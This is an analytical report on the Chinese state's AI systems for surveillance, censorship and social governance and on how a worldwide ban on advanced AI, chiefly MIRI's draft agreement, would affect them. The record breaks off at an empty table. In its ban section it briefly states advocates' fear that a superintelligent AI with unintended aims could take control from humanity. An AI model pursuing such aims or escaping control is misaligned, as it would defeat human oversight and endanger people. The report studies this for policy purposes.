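# China's AI systems for surveillance and social governance under a worldwide ban on advanced AI

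## How the Chinese state uses AI to police, censor and manage society

The Chinese state uses artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces and number plates, search police records, filter what people post online and run the daily business of cities. Officials class most of this as "social governance", which covers the monitoring, services, dispute handling and controls the state uses to keep social order. They use the term "political security" when the aim is to protect the Communist Party's rule and ideology.

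Some AI researchers and campaigners want a worldwide ban on developing more advanced AI because they fear that people could not control it. Such a ban would be unlikely to last without China, so it matters whether it would remove or weaken the Chinese state's systems for surveillance and social governance, and whether fear of that loss would influence Beijing's response. Much depends on what these systems consist of. They developed over more than twenty years under different agencies and from different suppliers, and much of what foreign reporting calls AI is older and simpler: databases, fixed rules and home visits by officials.

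### Cameras and recognition

Skynet, the best-known camera programme, dates from 2005, according to Global Voices, a citizen-media site. It mainly covers cities and links street cameras to software that identifies the people they film. From 2015 a second programme, Sharp Eyes, extended camera surveillance to small towns and villages. Its forerunner was in Pingyi, a county with a million residents and about 300 police officers. The local government there had installed more than 28,500 cameras by 2016, and residents could watch the footage through a box on their televisions and press a button to call the police. Planners in Beijing wanted cameras in all key public spaces by 2020. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that the country had come close and put the total at more than 200 million public and private cameras.

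Face recognition software first finds the faces in a video frame. A neural network, a program that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules, then turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The system compares the new list with lists made from stored photographs and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. Police keep separate collections for people they are looking for, which Chinese purchasing documents call blacklists. Other programs read number plates, estimate crowd density or flag badly parked cars.

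*State of Surveillance* (2020), by the Asia Society's online magazine ChinaFile, provides the fullest evidence on who bought this equipment. It analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. One contract award used the phrase "human face" in 2009, and about 470 did in 2019. That year, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment. Face recognition was still less common than the camera totals suggest. Officials in Chongxin county, Gansu province, asked for nearly 400 cameras in 2019 and listed five as suitable for face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists. Such counts may understate the reach of the software, which can work on footage from any camera that is sharp enough. But the notices record what officials meant to buy, and ChinaFile cautioned that they are a poor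 guide to what officials installed or how well they used it.

Sources disagree about who pays for surveillance. CSET reports that much of the money comes from the central government, while ChinaFile found that local governments do most of the buying, to meet targets set by Beijing. The known sums fit ChinaFile's account better. Beijing gave out 3.1 billion renminbi for Sharp Eyes between 2015 and the end of 2017, but contracts from 2016 to 2020 that mention Sharp Eyes total more than 14 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion), excluding all other programmes. Contracts from 2018 show that officials in the city of Zhoukou were spending as much on surveillance as on education. The money goes to Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the recognition specialists SenseTime and Megvii.

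Local police are now refitting the older cameras. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation from May 2026, described new equipment that flags behaviour as well as faces, some of it with language models that let officers search footage by typing a description. Hong Kong, which has its own police force, acted later, extending face recognition across its public camera network in November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) listed crowd monitoring, plate reading and suspect tracking among the uses.

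### Police databases and the platforms that join them

A face match is of little use to police unless they can link it to a record of the person. The Ministry of Public Security, which directs the national police, began building those records in the early 2000s under a programme named Golden Shield. The programme, known abroad mostly for internet censorship, also gave police databases covering the household registration, past travel and criminal history of 96 per cent of citizens. Local versions included blacklists, and police sent an officer when a listed person tried to book a train or a flight.

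Chinese police found it easier to collect information than to share it. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) explains that each police department used to treat intelligence as its own property and withhold it from rivals. The ministry's remedy was as much organisational as technical. It adopted "intelligence-led policing", a British management model from the 1990s, and set up joint intelligence departments at every level from the ministry down to the county. One Chinese analyst counted 28,000 staff in these departments in 2015.

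From about 2017 the police called this effort "smart policing". *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) reviews a 2018 handbook on the subject from Tsinghua University in Beijing. NetAskari is the pseudonym of a cybersecurity researcher who once worked as a journalist in China. Much of the 277-page handbook covers technical groundwork, such as common file formats and a single code for each person so that searches run faster. Its screenshots, from the police of Hunan province, show that an officer can see how many former convicts, drug users and members of ethnic minorities live in the district, who has just checked into which hotel, who is on which train, whom a person telephones, and what is in their bank records. The officer needs a login and internal permission, but no court order.

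A more recent account comes from the same researcher, so the two are not independent. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reported that NetAskari had found an unprotected demonstration version of a dashboard for the police of Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics. It held real data, including passport photographs and telephone numbers of foreign journalists and the carriage and seat numbers of arriving travellers. Some journalists were tagged "trackable", and the system could automatically alert the police when they entered the area.

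The most intrusive platform is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, the north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, draws on reverse engineering of the phone app through which officials use the platform. The IJOP takes in data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. Officials add more during home visits, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The platform then sends officers on "investigative missions" concerning, for example, someone who drives a car registered to another person, uses more electricity than normal or has left their home district without permission. Having WhatsApp or any of 50 other network tools on one's phone also counts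 as suspicious.

Little of this needs machine learning. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple conditional statements of the form "if a, then b", though it could not see inside the central system. The regional police manage the platform, which a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group supplied. It relied on human labour, and the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from other agencies to visit households and report on them. Despite the system's simplicity, the authorities used its lists to help decide whom to send to "political education" camps. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow the output anyway.

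Outside Xinjiang, surveillance systems were still poorly connected when ChinaFile examined them in 2020. No single database held the country's surveillance data, and even an advanced local system could lose track of a target who crossed into another county. Local police have since bought a good deal of integration software. NetAskari thinks the network often works remarkably well, but describes the merging of provincial data as unfinished.

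### Filtering what people say online

Chinese rules require internet companies to censor their own users at their own expense. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes most of these rules. Since March 2022 they have also covered recommendation software, which must promote "mainstream values" and keep forbidden material out of people's feeds.

The largest platforms have built censorship tools and sell them to smaller firms. Baidu's system, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, estimates how likely it is that a text, image, recording or live stream falls into a prohibited category. Depending on the estimate, the system blocks the item, slows its spread or queues it for a human reviewer. Accounts with repeated violations receive risk scores and heavier penalties. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, sells a system that can check group messages and nicknames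 inside a company's own office software. Baidu also reports having helped public security agencies in more than 100 criminal cases, with an emphasis on fraud and cybercrime.

Software now does much of the censorship and can delete a banned post within seconds. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still want people to judge satire, coded language and shifts in what is politically sensitive, and to review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. Censors have begun to use language models for some of this work too.

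### Grids, city platforms and hotlines

Grid management, the oldest method of neighbourhood control still in use, involves hardly any AI. Under this system, which Beijing tried out in 2004, local governments divide a town into small cells and pay workers to watch each one. Grid workers keep track of residents and their complaints, note broken street lamps and unfamiliar visitors, and report to their superiors. A former mayor of Guangzhou estimated in 2016 that a worker with 200 families would know the basic facts about each of them in about three months. Software came later, first for filing reports and then for helping to monitor the cells.

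City-management platforms, or "city brains", show these reports and sensor data on one screen. The platform of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, opened in 2018 and tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, park visitors and rubbish violations. In 2021 Western media reported that at least 290,000 cameras were connected to it. Township platforms sit below the district platform, and villages and housing estates sit below the townships. When the township of Zhangjiang bought its platform in 2023, with Baidu as the eventual supplier, it asked for software that would both spot illegally parked vehicles and street vendors and monitor crowds in real time, raising an alarm when needed. In 2019 a Shanghai news outlet reported that the district platform shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

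Residents volunteer information when they call the government hotline, 12345 in most cities, to complain about heating, noise, unpaid wages or officials. Operators turn each call into a work order, and software helps sort the orders by subject and place and send them to the responsible office. Since 2019, Beijing has ranked its districts partly by how quickly they respond. The calls also give the leadership an early sign of where anger is building and which local officials are failing. City and district governments run and pay for these services, usually through contracts with technology companies.

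### From a camera image to an arrest

In 2020, the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that a street camera in Hangzhou, in eastern China, had flagged a man as a match for a known fugitive. Police arrested him within 17 minutes.

The newspaper's story, as Ryan and colleagues relay it, covers only the match, the alert, the dispatch of officers and the time. Purchasing documents suggest how the system probably worked. A year earlier, the Party's law-and-order commission in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, had bought a face-recognition system with room for 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold. In a system of that kind, the camera sends its pictures to a server, where software reduces the man's face to numbers and compares them with the blacklists. When the score for an entry passes that list's threshold, the platform retrieves the name, identity number and reason for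 the listing, and adds the camera's location. An alert appears in the command centre, an operator looks at it, and a patrol goes out. Only the recognition step used machine learning. The rest depended on a well-kept list, a data connection and officers close enough to act.

A police newspaper would naturally report a success, and a wanted man is easy to identify because his picture is already on file. Police can use the same process for political purposes. During the late 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, they traced even people who had covered their faces and went to their homes to warn them.

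Prosecutors and judges may also use AI after an arrest. Shanghai's "206 System", developed by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, links the records of police, prosecutors and courts. It gives prosecutors and judges an estimate of how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that it drew on more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history.

### Social credit is not a single score

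China has no national score that decides whether a citizen may fly, borrow money or send a child to a good school, although many people believe that an AI system gives everyone one. The social credit system, which the State Council (China's cabinet) set out in a plan in 2014, is a loose collection of registers and blacklists under many agencies. Much of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes, meet safety rules and honour contracts. The best-known list of individuals belongs to the courts. It names people who fail to obey a judgment, typically by not paying a debt when they could, and bars them from flights, high-speed trains and other expensive purchases. These penalties are sometimes harsh, but courts decide whom to list under written rules, without any prediction by an algorithm.

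The belief had some basis, as some cities did try points schemes. Rongcheng, on the Shandong coast, gave each resident 1,000 points to start and added or subtracted points for listed acts. Local officials did much of the recording by hand. In 2015 a private company, Ant Financial, launched Sesame Credit, a commercial rating for its payment customers. Foreign reports often confused these schemes with the 2014 plan and described face recognition as part of it.

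Many parts of the system do use other kinds of scores. Two counties in Gansu wanted a camera system that would give each passer-by a daily total of risk points, with points for things such as a first visit to the area. Tencent rates accounts, and the 206 System rates suspects. But each score serves a separate office and purpose, and there is no good evidence that they feed into a common ranking of citizens. The distinction matters for the effects of a ban because a court's list of debtors would work just as well without any new AI models.

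### What the state says it is for

The government presents these systems as public safety measures within its wider "Peaceful China" initiative, which covers crime, disputes, disasters and national security. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and names AI as a main driver of the country's growing safety, but it does not explain how AI's effect was separated from other causes. Its examples are traffic robots in Wuxi, software that detects approaches by telephone fraudsters, and earthquake warnings that reach more than 400 million people. In a 2019 opt-in survey by a Beijing research centre, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that face recognition had made places such as stations, schools and shopping areas safer, although 57 per cent worried that someone could track their movements.

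Critics argue that the purpose of the surveillance is to keep the Party in power. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), which drew on ChinaFile's collection of police bidding documents, concluded that the goal was to find out as much as possible about each person's identity, activities and social connections, and that this could help the government maintain authoritarian rule. Human Rights Watch examined the behaviour that the IJOP flags in Xinjiang and judged that countering real terrorism was not a central goal, since most of the behaviour had no clear link to violence.

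The Chinese state's own documents support its critics' account of what the systems are for. The 2015 policy behind Sharp Eyes, issued by nine Party and government bodies, listed "social stability" and national security as purposes alongside fighting crime. Government documents of the period use identical wording to express concern that people can now travel easily, band together across jurisdictions and "assemble illegally". *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the city's police were just as open in November 2026, saying that their cameras serve national security as well as crime-fighting. The police added that officers review every match and that the force keeps personal data for six months at most. Chinese officials do not separate public safety from the Party's security, and they buy the same equipment for both.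 The state and its critics therefore disagree less about the systems' purpose than about whether that purpose is legitimate.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and the idea of a ban

Until about 2023, nearly all the AI that the Chinese state used to police, censor and manage society was narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as matching faces or reading number plates. General-purpose models can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next and can then summarise case files, sort complaints or answer questions. Chinese companies make some of the best models that anyone can download. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added one of them, DeepSeek-R1, to its city platform, and many local police forces made similar announcements that year.

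Both kinds of system are first trained and then used. In training, a computer runs through examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, which leaves its parameters unchanged, is called inference. Developers can also train an existing model further, for instance on police documents. This is called post-training, and it normally costs far less than the original training run.

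Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The base model under DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a large face-recognition network that needs about 50 billion operations to process one picture, training on 100 million pictures takes about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, because training takes about three times as much computation per picture as use. That is roughly 200,000 times less than the language model took. Inference takes a similar amount of computation per step in both. The language model needs 2 × N, or about 74 billion, operations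 for each token it writes, though an answer may run to a thousand tokens and a face needs only one pass.

A frontier AI ban is an international agreement that forbids developing AI above a set level of capability. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Advocates argue that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would pursue the aims its makers intended, and that one with other aims could take control from humanity or wipe it out. They do not expect a company or government to stop while its rivals continue, so they want all the major powers to stop together, under inspection. The main detailed example is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations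 (FLOP), because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks, and inspectors have some hope of finding and counting those chips.

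## The view that a ban would leave these systems largely untouched

MIRI's draft agreement restricts the development of new AI models but contains very little about how governments may use existing ones. On a plain reading, Beijing could sign it and keep its cameras, police databases, censorship software and the language models that now run on some city platforms. If so, fear of losing these systems would give it little reason to refuse.

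Hardly anyone has argued that a ban would leave Chinese surveillance in particular largely untouched. The case rests on the text of a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and on remarks they made to reassure readers that a halt would spare ordinary uses of AI. They do count mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of advanced AI, and they expect a halt to reduce the misuse of powerful models, but they mostly have in mind models that nobody has built yet. For the present, they aim to stop dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". In the draft, "safe" means unlikely to lead to superintelligence, so the platform whose lists helped officials in Xinjiang choose whom to send to the camps would count as safe.

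### What the draft forbids and what it leaves alone

The agreement forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For a run between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it beforehand, give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A developer needs no permission for a run below 10^22 FLOP. A third limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

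Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. It describes the Strict Threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. That gamble, like nearly all of the draft's restrictions, concerns large general-purpose models.

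Existing models would stay in use, including those trained with more compute than the new limit allows. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, and Scher and colleagues conclude that no agreement could feasibly stop people from using the copies, though it could stop large modifications. One of these models is DeepSeek-R1, which Hangzhou and many police forces adopted in 2025. They could keep running it as long as they had the hardware, subject to the separate rules on declaring and inspecting chips.

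The draft's definition of AI is broad enough to include facial recognition, since it covers systems that learn from experience and improve. Scher and colleagues call the definition "possibly too broad" and want it refined to clearly exclude "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems". This remark is in the commentary and would not be binding, but it is good evidence of how the drafters would answer a Chinese negotiator who asked whether they meant to restrict surveillance cameras. The definition may hardly matter anyway, because the training limits don't apply to a system whose training run is small enough.

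### The arithmetic

For an image network, the computation in a training run is roughly:

operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of passes

The 3 covers one forward run through the network and a backward step, which takes about twice as much computation and calculates how to adjust the parameters. A pass goes through the whole collection of pictures once, and developers usually make many passes.

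Training a face recognition network that needs 24 billion operations per image on 17 million photographs, in 20 passes, would take 24 billion × 3 × 17 million × 20, or about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/400 of the Monitored Threshold and 1/40,000 of the Strict Threshold. These illustrative inputs are close to the larger networks and photo collections that academic researchers in face recognition share openly, though a commercial supplier may well use more.

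A supplier could use a network that needed ten times as much computation per photograph, train it on ten times as many photographs, and still use only 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a quarter of the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most an owner could keep together undeclared, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP if they ran at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the smaller recogniser would take 25 minutes to train. Face networks probably use such chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed, training would take about four hours.

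Some newer police software takes more computing to train. Software that lets an officer search footage by typing a description needs a model that has learned to match pictures with sentences. Suppose the model takes 160 billion operations to process a picture and trains on 400 million captioned pictures for 32 passes, which is about the scale of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Training the picture-processing part alone would then take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than half the Monitored Threshold. A supplier would need the inspectors' approval to train a much better model from scratch, but it could also adapt an existing model to street cameras with a small fraction of the computing.

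As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. Suppose a provincial police department further trains an existing 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens of case files, as much text as several thousand novels. That would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/24 of the Monitored Threshold and less than 1/200 of the limit for post-training.

Police could do a good deal of further training even on DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train a successor from scratch at that scale. But because the model uses only 37 billion parameters at a time, police could train it on about 45 billion more tokens before reaching the Monitored Threshold, and 450 billion before reaching the post-training limit. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the model learns from the best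 of many trial answers, and writing those answers also takes computation. The draft sets its limits for each run and leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. A department that updated its model every year might never come near a limit, although inspectors would surely object if anyone split one large run into smaller ones.

Baidu and SenseTime also build general-purpose models, but it is harder to say where the surveillance suppliers' largest models fall, because reliable public figures for the computation used to train them are scarce. A new model with 30 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and need approval from both inspectors. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the Strict Threshold after 2.4 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the text that DeepSeek used for its base model. Money would not be the obstacle,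 since MIRI estimates that a training run at the Strict Threshold costs around a million dollars. The suppliers could therefore retrain their face and number-plate readers as often as they liked and keep every large model they had finished, but they would lose the right to build bigger ones.

### Research on narrow systems could continue

Limits on computation would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with less of it, so Article VIII of the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the computation they need, training methods that would let developers escape monitoring, and improvements in AI chips and chip manufacturing. The agreement's research office would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision.

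The same article permits and encourages research on particular applications if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling, robots for specific tasks and, finally, "other specialized applications". MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft from May 2026, gives the same account. Policing is not among the examples, but the list is open, and the test is whether the work makes AI more capable in general. Work on recognising people by their walk, or on reading number plates in fog, would pass easily.

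The two kinds of research are harder to separate than the examples suggest. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory developed residual connections, a way of wiring very deep networks, while working on image recognition. Nearly every large language model now uses them. An inspector at the time would probably have allowed the work as research on a particular application. If a police laboratory had an equally good idea under the agreement, its work could turn out to be restricted research.

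The draft's wording on chips might also reach surveillance. It restricts research into more efficient AI chips, defines such chips to include specialised AI processors of every kind, and sets no minimum size. Many modern cameras contain a small processor of this sort to analyse pictures on the spot, so the restriction, read literally, would hold back the design of better camera processors. This is probably broader than the drafters intend, since they leave the precise definition to an annex. In any case, cameras would work as well as before with the processors they already have.

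Much of what makes surveillance more effective requires no AI research. Police could connect an existing model to more databases, clean up their records or write better instructions for the model, all without changing its parameters. Many local systems were still poorly connected when ChinaFile and NetAskari looked at them, so Beijing may have more to gain from this kind of work than from a better recognition algorithm. The draft provides for tests of whether new ways of prompting have made old models dangerous, but those tests would be unlikely to flag an officer's improved search of hotel records.

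### The veto and the exemptions

Beijing could also block any lasting change to the rules. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Council decisions and amendments to the agreement require consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement day to day. Other governments therefore could not outvote China to add a clause against face recognition, and Washington could not on its own lower the limits far enough to cover ordinary surveillance software. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days without the council's approval.

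A veto helps a government keep what it has more than it helps it gain anything new. Article IV lets the technical body exempt certain activities from the normal training limits, so that a developer could exceed the Strict Threshold under supervision or expect approval for a training run below it. The article lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. Chinese officials class policing as public safety, but "safety evaluations" here means tests of AI models. Policing could qualify only as one of the other activities, and the United States could block that exemption.

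An American inspector could likewise refuse any training run above 10^22 FLOP, or demand changes to it. There is some reason to expect refusals, because in 2019 the US government put Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii on an export blacklist for their part in the repression in Xinjiang. It would be odd for the same government to approve a large new police model from one of them. China could still train whatever it wanted below 10^22 FLOP, so the inspections would barely constrain recognition software, but they could block a new language model made for the police.

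### How secure the permissions are

The free use of existing models depends on a judgment that may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They added that if someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when used, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. Models have become far more capable since then. Negotiators today might decide that the strongest ones no longer qualify for free use, and they would then have to discuss which models a Chinese ministry may run and for what purposes.

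This is the weakest point in the argument that Beijing would lose little, but it affects only some of the systems the state uses. A face recogniser cannot do AI research, so there would be no reason for controls on inference to cover it. A general-purpose model that sorts hotline complaints could be switched to other work, and to rule that out, inspectors would need to restrict the model or monitor how people used it.

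Negotiators might also lower the thresholds. MIRI is open to changing its numbers, and it expects the computation needed for a given level of ability to keep falling until an agreement takes effect. It cites an estimate that this computation falls threefold each year, but thinks the recent pace is much faster. If talks took two years and negotiators then cut every limit ninefold to offset the threefold yearly fall, the Monitored Threshold would drop to about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The face recogniser in the example above would still be about 45 times below it, but the model that matches pictures with sentences would now need approval.

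If the limits kept falling threefold a year from their present level, the Monitored Threshold would reach the face recogniser after about five and a half years. Probably no one could enforce a limit that low. A reader of MIRI's post remarked that even a limit of 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can reach in 27 hours, would be very impractical to police. The restrictions on research exist largely to prevent the limits from falling like this. Any permanent cut would also need China's agreement, which Beijing would presumably give only if it feared superintelligence more than it valued the software.

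### Other designs

A ban with a higher limit would restrict Beijing even less. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a Californian law does so above 10^26. Neither law bans such models, but if an international agreement adopted one of those figures as its limit, Chinese companies could keep training new models with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, or 25 times as much under the Californian figure.

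The voting rules could substantially affect how a ban applies to China. MIRI's researchers based their draft on *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier text has the same limits on training, but its 15-member council takes most decisions by majority. China would have a permanent seat but only one vote, so the other members could lower the thresholds over its objection. An exemption for police models would need the support of two thirds of the council. The earlier text is more lenient toward China in one respect, because a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, and no American inspector can stop it alone.

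The answer changes most under a treaty that also forbids people to keep and use large models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, proposes one. Its signatories would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP for civilian and military purposes, with no exception for models that already exist. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and rules that protect fundamental rights. The table applies the two sets of rules to the examples used so far, plus a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on two trillion tokens before the agreement began.

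| System | Training computation (FLOP) | The draft agreement | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | 2.4 × 10^19 | Free to train and use | Free to train and use |
| Model that matches pictures with sentences | 6 × 10^21 | Free to train and use | Only with safeguards |
| Existing 70-billion-parameter language model | 8.4 × 10^23 | Free to use; further training up to 10^23, with approval above 10^22 | Only with safeguards |
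| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Free to use; further training up to 10^23, with approval above 10^22 | Nobody may keep or use it |

Under Miotti's treaty, a city platform that runs on DeepSeek-R1 would have to go back to a smaller model or older software, but the cameras and face matching would carry on. Each government would write and enforce its own rules to protect fundamental rights, and Beijing already maintains that its policing respects the law, so the demand for such rules is less of a threat to political policing than it sounds.

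Miotti's wording has at least one gap. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit arithmetic, so a lawyer could argue that the model never crossed the threshold. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations in the format used. A ban on possession would also be very hard to verify, because DeepSeek-R1 fits on one ordinary hard disk and outsiders would struggle to establish that a security ministry had deleted every copy.

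Other proposals would allow stronger models, but under joint control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty designs, describes a plan by Bilge for an international laboratory that would develop all models above 10^23 FLOP, and one by Miotti and Wasil that sets the threshold at 10^24. China would give up its own largest models in exchange for a share in the jointly developed ones. The effect on surveillance would depend on the terms of access, and the other members might well refuse to let police forces use the models.

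These designs also differ in how much future improvement Beijing would give up. MIRI's draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario delays superintelligence only until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Chinese suppliers could therefore keep getting better models in the meantime.

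## The view that the state would lose tools it is coming to depend on

Under MIRI's draft, the Chinese state could keep the models it already has, but Chinese companies would have to stop training bigger ones. Since early 2025, police forces, prosecutors, prisons and censors have been adding language models to their work, and the central government wants them to go much further. A ban would hardly matter if the state still relied only on cameras, databases and home visits. But if language models are about to become as useful to the police as face recognition, a ban would halt their development just as the state begins to rely on them.

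Some analysts argue that the Chinese state is coming to depend on these tools. Ryan and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that language models and other new AI are making the Party's control more precise. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) describes a growing reliance on "intelligentization", the official term for building AI into police and security work. The claim that Beijing would resist a ban for this reason is an inference from such findings. The inference is reasonable because Beijing has just told every county to adopt the technology, and governments rarely give up a technology so soon after ordering its adoption.

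### What a language model adds

Chinese police had more information than they could use long before language models. NetAskari writes that the security agencies always struggled to process what they collected, and that many regional officers lacked the training to enter data properly. Older software works well on data in fixed fields, such as number plates or hotel check-ins. But much of what the police know is in interview notes, complaint calls, chat messages and video, which a database can store but not easily compare.

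In a hypothetical case, workers on a building site have gone unpaid for two months. Three of them call the city hotline, a fourth gets into a fight with the foreman, and someone uses a chat group to invite colleagues to "drink tea" outside the developer's office on Friday.

The model first turns documents into data. Given the police report on the fight and an instruction to list every person, place, telephone number and grievance, it returns a completed form. It does the same with hotline calls after speech recognition converts them into text. It doesn't need separate training for each kind of document, and it can usually identify "the boss" near the end of the report as the foreman named at the start.

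The next step is to link related complaints. An ordinary database can match two identical telephone numbers, but it fails when one caller gives the name of the site and another gives the street. Software instead converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as face recognition does with faces, and retrieves the passages whose lists are most alike. The model then summarizes them together, stating, for example, that four complaints concern one employer and perhaps forty workers. It can also connect the wrong people, and a summary containing that mistake will be just as fluent as a correct one.

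For video, an image network converts a frame into tokens that the language model can process alongside words. The model might describe the frame as showing about thirty men in work clothes outside an office, two of them carrying a rolled banner. An officer who later searches for "banner" will find the scene, even though nobody built a banner detector. With older systems, a supplier had to collect and label thousands of examples of each thing the police wanted to find.

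The message about tea is the hardest part. A list of banned words would let it through. A model that also has the rest of the conversation, and perhaps the address, can guess that the message is a call to gather. It does worse when the code is new or the meaning depends on something nobody wrote down.

Each of these steps existed in some form before 2023, but each required a separate program. With general-purpose models, one system can do all of them, and an officer can instruct it in plain Chinese. For a police force whose main problem has been linking its records, that is a bigger gain than slightly more accurate face recognition.

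### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy and the government. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy with no single fund or project behind it. Its six parts are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and international cooperation. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates the work with the industry ministry and the internet regulator.

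Ryan and colleagues regard the governance part as the most important for human rights. They say it promotes AI in social management, predictive policing, emergency response and population policy. The plan also aims to have the newest AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 per cent of key areas of the economy and government by 2027. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Before the plan, when Premier Li Qiang introduced the initiative in 2024, the government's work report already presented AI as a way to modernise social governance quickly, according to AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest*.

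AI Plus is better evidence of what Beijing wants than any police announcement, because it comes from the cabinet and local officials are accountable for carrying it out. But it gives the view in this section only limited support. Governance is one of the plan's six parts, and a leadership worried about losing AI Plus would probably worry at least as much about factories and laboratories as about policing. The plan is also mainly about using AI. A county with a 2027 target will meet it with models that exist now or will exist within months, and a ban on training bigger ones need not prevent that.

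### Police, prosecutors, courts and prisons

Most of what outsiders know about language models in Chinese law enforcement comes from Ryan and colleagues. They read procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and officials' announcements, concentrating on areas where the use of AI had changed most between 2023 and 2025. This was a sensible way to find new systems, but it does not show how common they are across the country. The table lists the clearest cases from their study.

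| Place and date | Model or supplier | Stated purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
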